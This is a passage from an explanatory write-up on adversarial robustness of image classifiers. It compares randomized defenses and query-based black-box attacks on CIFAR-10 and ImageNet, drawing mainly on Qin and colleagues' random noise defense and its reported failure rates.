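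The usual scores are already comparable for an attacker who has a private copy and needs a particular image to get through. The robust accuracy of a deterministic classifier assumes that the attacker has found the worst perturbation, so more tries at the same image add nothing. Against a classifier that draws fresh randomness for each query, the chance that all k tries fail is the product of 1 − q over the perturbations submitted, where q is a perturbation's chance of success on one try. The attacker therefore does best by sending the perturbation with the highest q every time, and any-of-k accuracy measures the result. In this sense, the comparison by Wang and colleagues that put purifiers ahead of adversarially trained networks is fair.

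An attacker without a private copy has to search for a perturbation by submitting images to the deployed system. Each submission counts as a try, so a fair test allows the same total number of queries against both classifiers. Qin and colleagues allowed 10,000 per image. On CIFAR-10, they ran six attacks of this kind on an undefended deterministic network with a budget of 0.05 on pixel values between 0 and 1 (about 13/255), and a seventh with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The attacks failed on 0% to 6% of images, and successful ones took 137 to 582 queries on average. A login that locks after ten tries would stop nearly all such searches, but a filter that keeps no record of queries would not.

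### Noise that slows the attacker's search

Randomness can also help the defender by making the classifier's answers less useful to an attacker searching for an adversarial example. The random noise defense of Qin and colleagues adds fresh Gaussian noise to each submitted image and classifies the result once.

The attackers in their tests see the class scores. A typical attack submits an image and a copy altered by a small step in a random direction, then compares the true label's lead over the highest-scoring other class in each. If the lead shrinks, the attacker keeps the step. With the defense, each answer includes its own noise, so the difference between them may come from the noise instead of the step, and the attacker may keep a bad step or discard a good one.

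The effect of noise on the number of queries an attack needs depends on the ratio of the defender's noise, ν, to the attacker's step size, μ. Qin and colleagues proved an upper limit on the expected number of queries that grows in proportion to (ν/μ + 0.71)². Noise as large as the step raises this limit about sixfold, and noise twice as large raises it about 15-fold. The actual number of queries may rise by less.

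They also measured how often attacks failed within 10,000 queries. The table shows four of the seven attacks, with and without noise, on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one.

| Attack | Ordinary | Ordinary with noise | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1% | 5% | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| Square | 2% | 11.6% | 49.9% | 73.0% |
| SignHunter | 3% | 22.6% | 47.6% | 73.7% |
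| ECO | 0% | 68.8% | 48.4% | 91.1% |

With one try per image, noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.0 points for the ordinary network and 2.1 points for the adversarially trained one. Repeated tries would probably lower accuracy further.

The failure rates may even understate the benefit to the defender, because Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful once the loss for the attacked image falls below zero. Some of those successes may be chance misclassifications during the search.

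An attacker who knows about the noise can take larger steps. The *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin et al., 2021) reports that, on a smaller network with noise of 0.01, the NES attack failed on 62% of images with steps of 0.0001 and on none with steps of 0.01. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) had tested eight attacks and concluded that even a little noise neutralizes most attacks of this type. Qin and colleagues reply that this overestimates the protection small noise gives, because it doesn't allow for larger steps. However, larger steps can also make the attack less effective. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

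The attacker can also submit each image several times and average the answers. With the total held at 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers per image lowered Square's failure rate from 30% to 12% and SimBA's from 65% to 40%. ECO's rate rose from 72% to 79%, probably because the attack had fewer queries left for its search. Repeating a query may give the attacker a wrong answer by luck, and averaging the answers filters out some of the noise that hinders the search.

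Whether noise helps the defender overall depends on what the attacker can see. With an adversarially trained network, noise raised the failure rate of all seven query attacks by 4 to 43 points. Wang and colleagues added a different kind of randomness to such networks, gave the attacker a private copy and ten tries, and found a loss of 12 to 25 points. None of these studies tested the same system against both attackers. An operator whose network is available for download should give more weight to the result with a private copy, while one whose network is secret has some reason to value noise for slowing the attacker's search. Secrecy protects only partially, because an attacker can train a substitute network and build perturbations on it. Qin and colleagues did not test such attacks.

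Voting makes lucky wrong answers rarer on images where most draws are right, but Qin and colleagues point out that it also gives a searching attacker more accurate answers. Consistent with this, Maho and colleagues found that smoothing held up better against label-only attacks when it used fewer noisy copies. An operator who adds a vote to improve any-of-k accuracy should therefore rerun the query attacks on the voting system.
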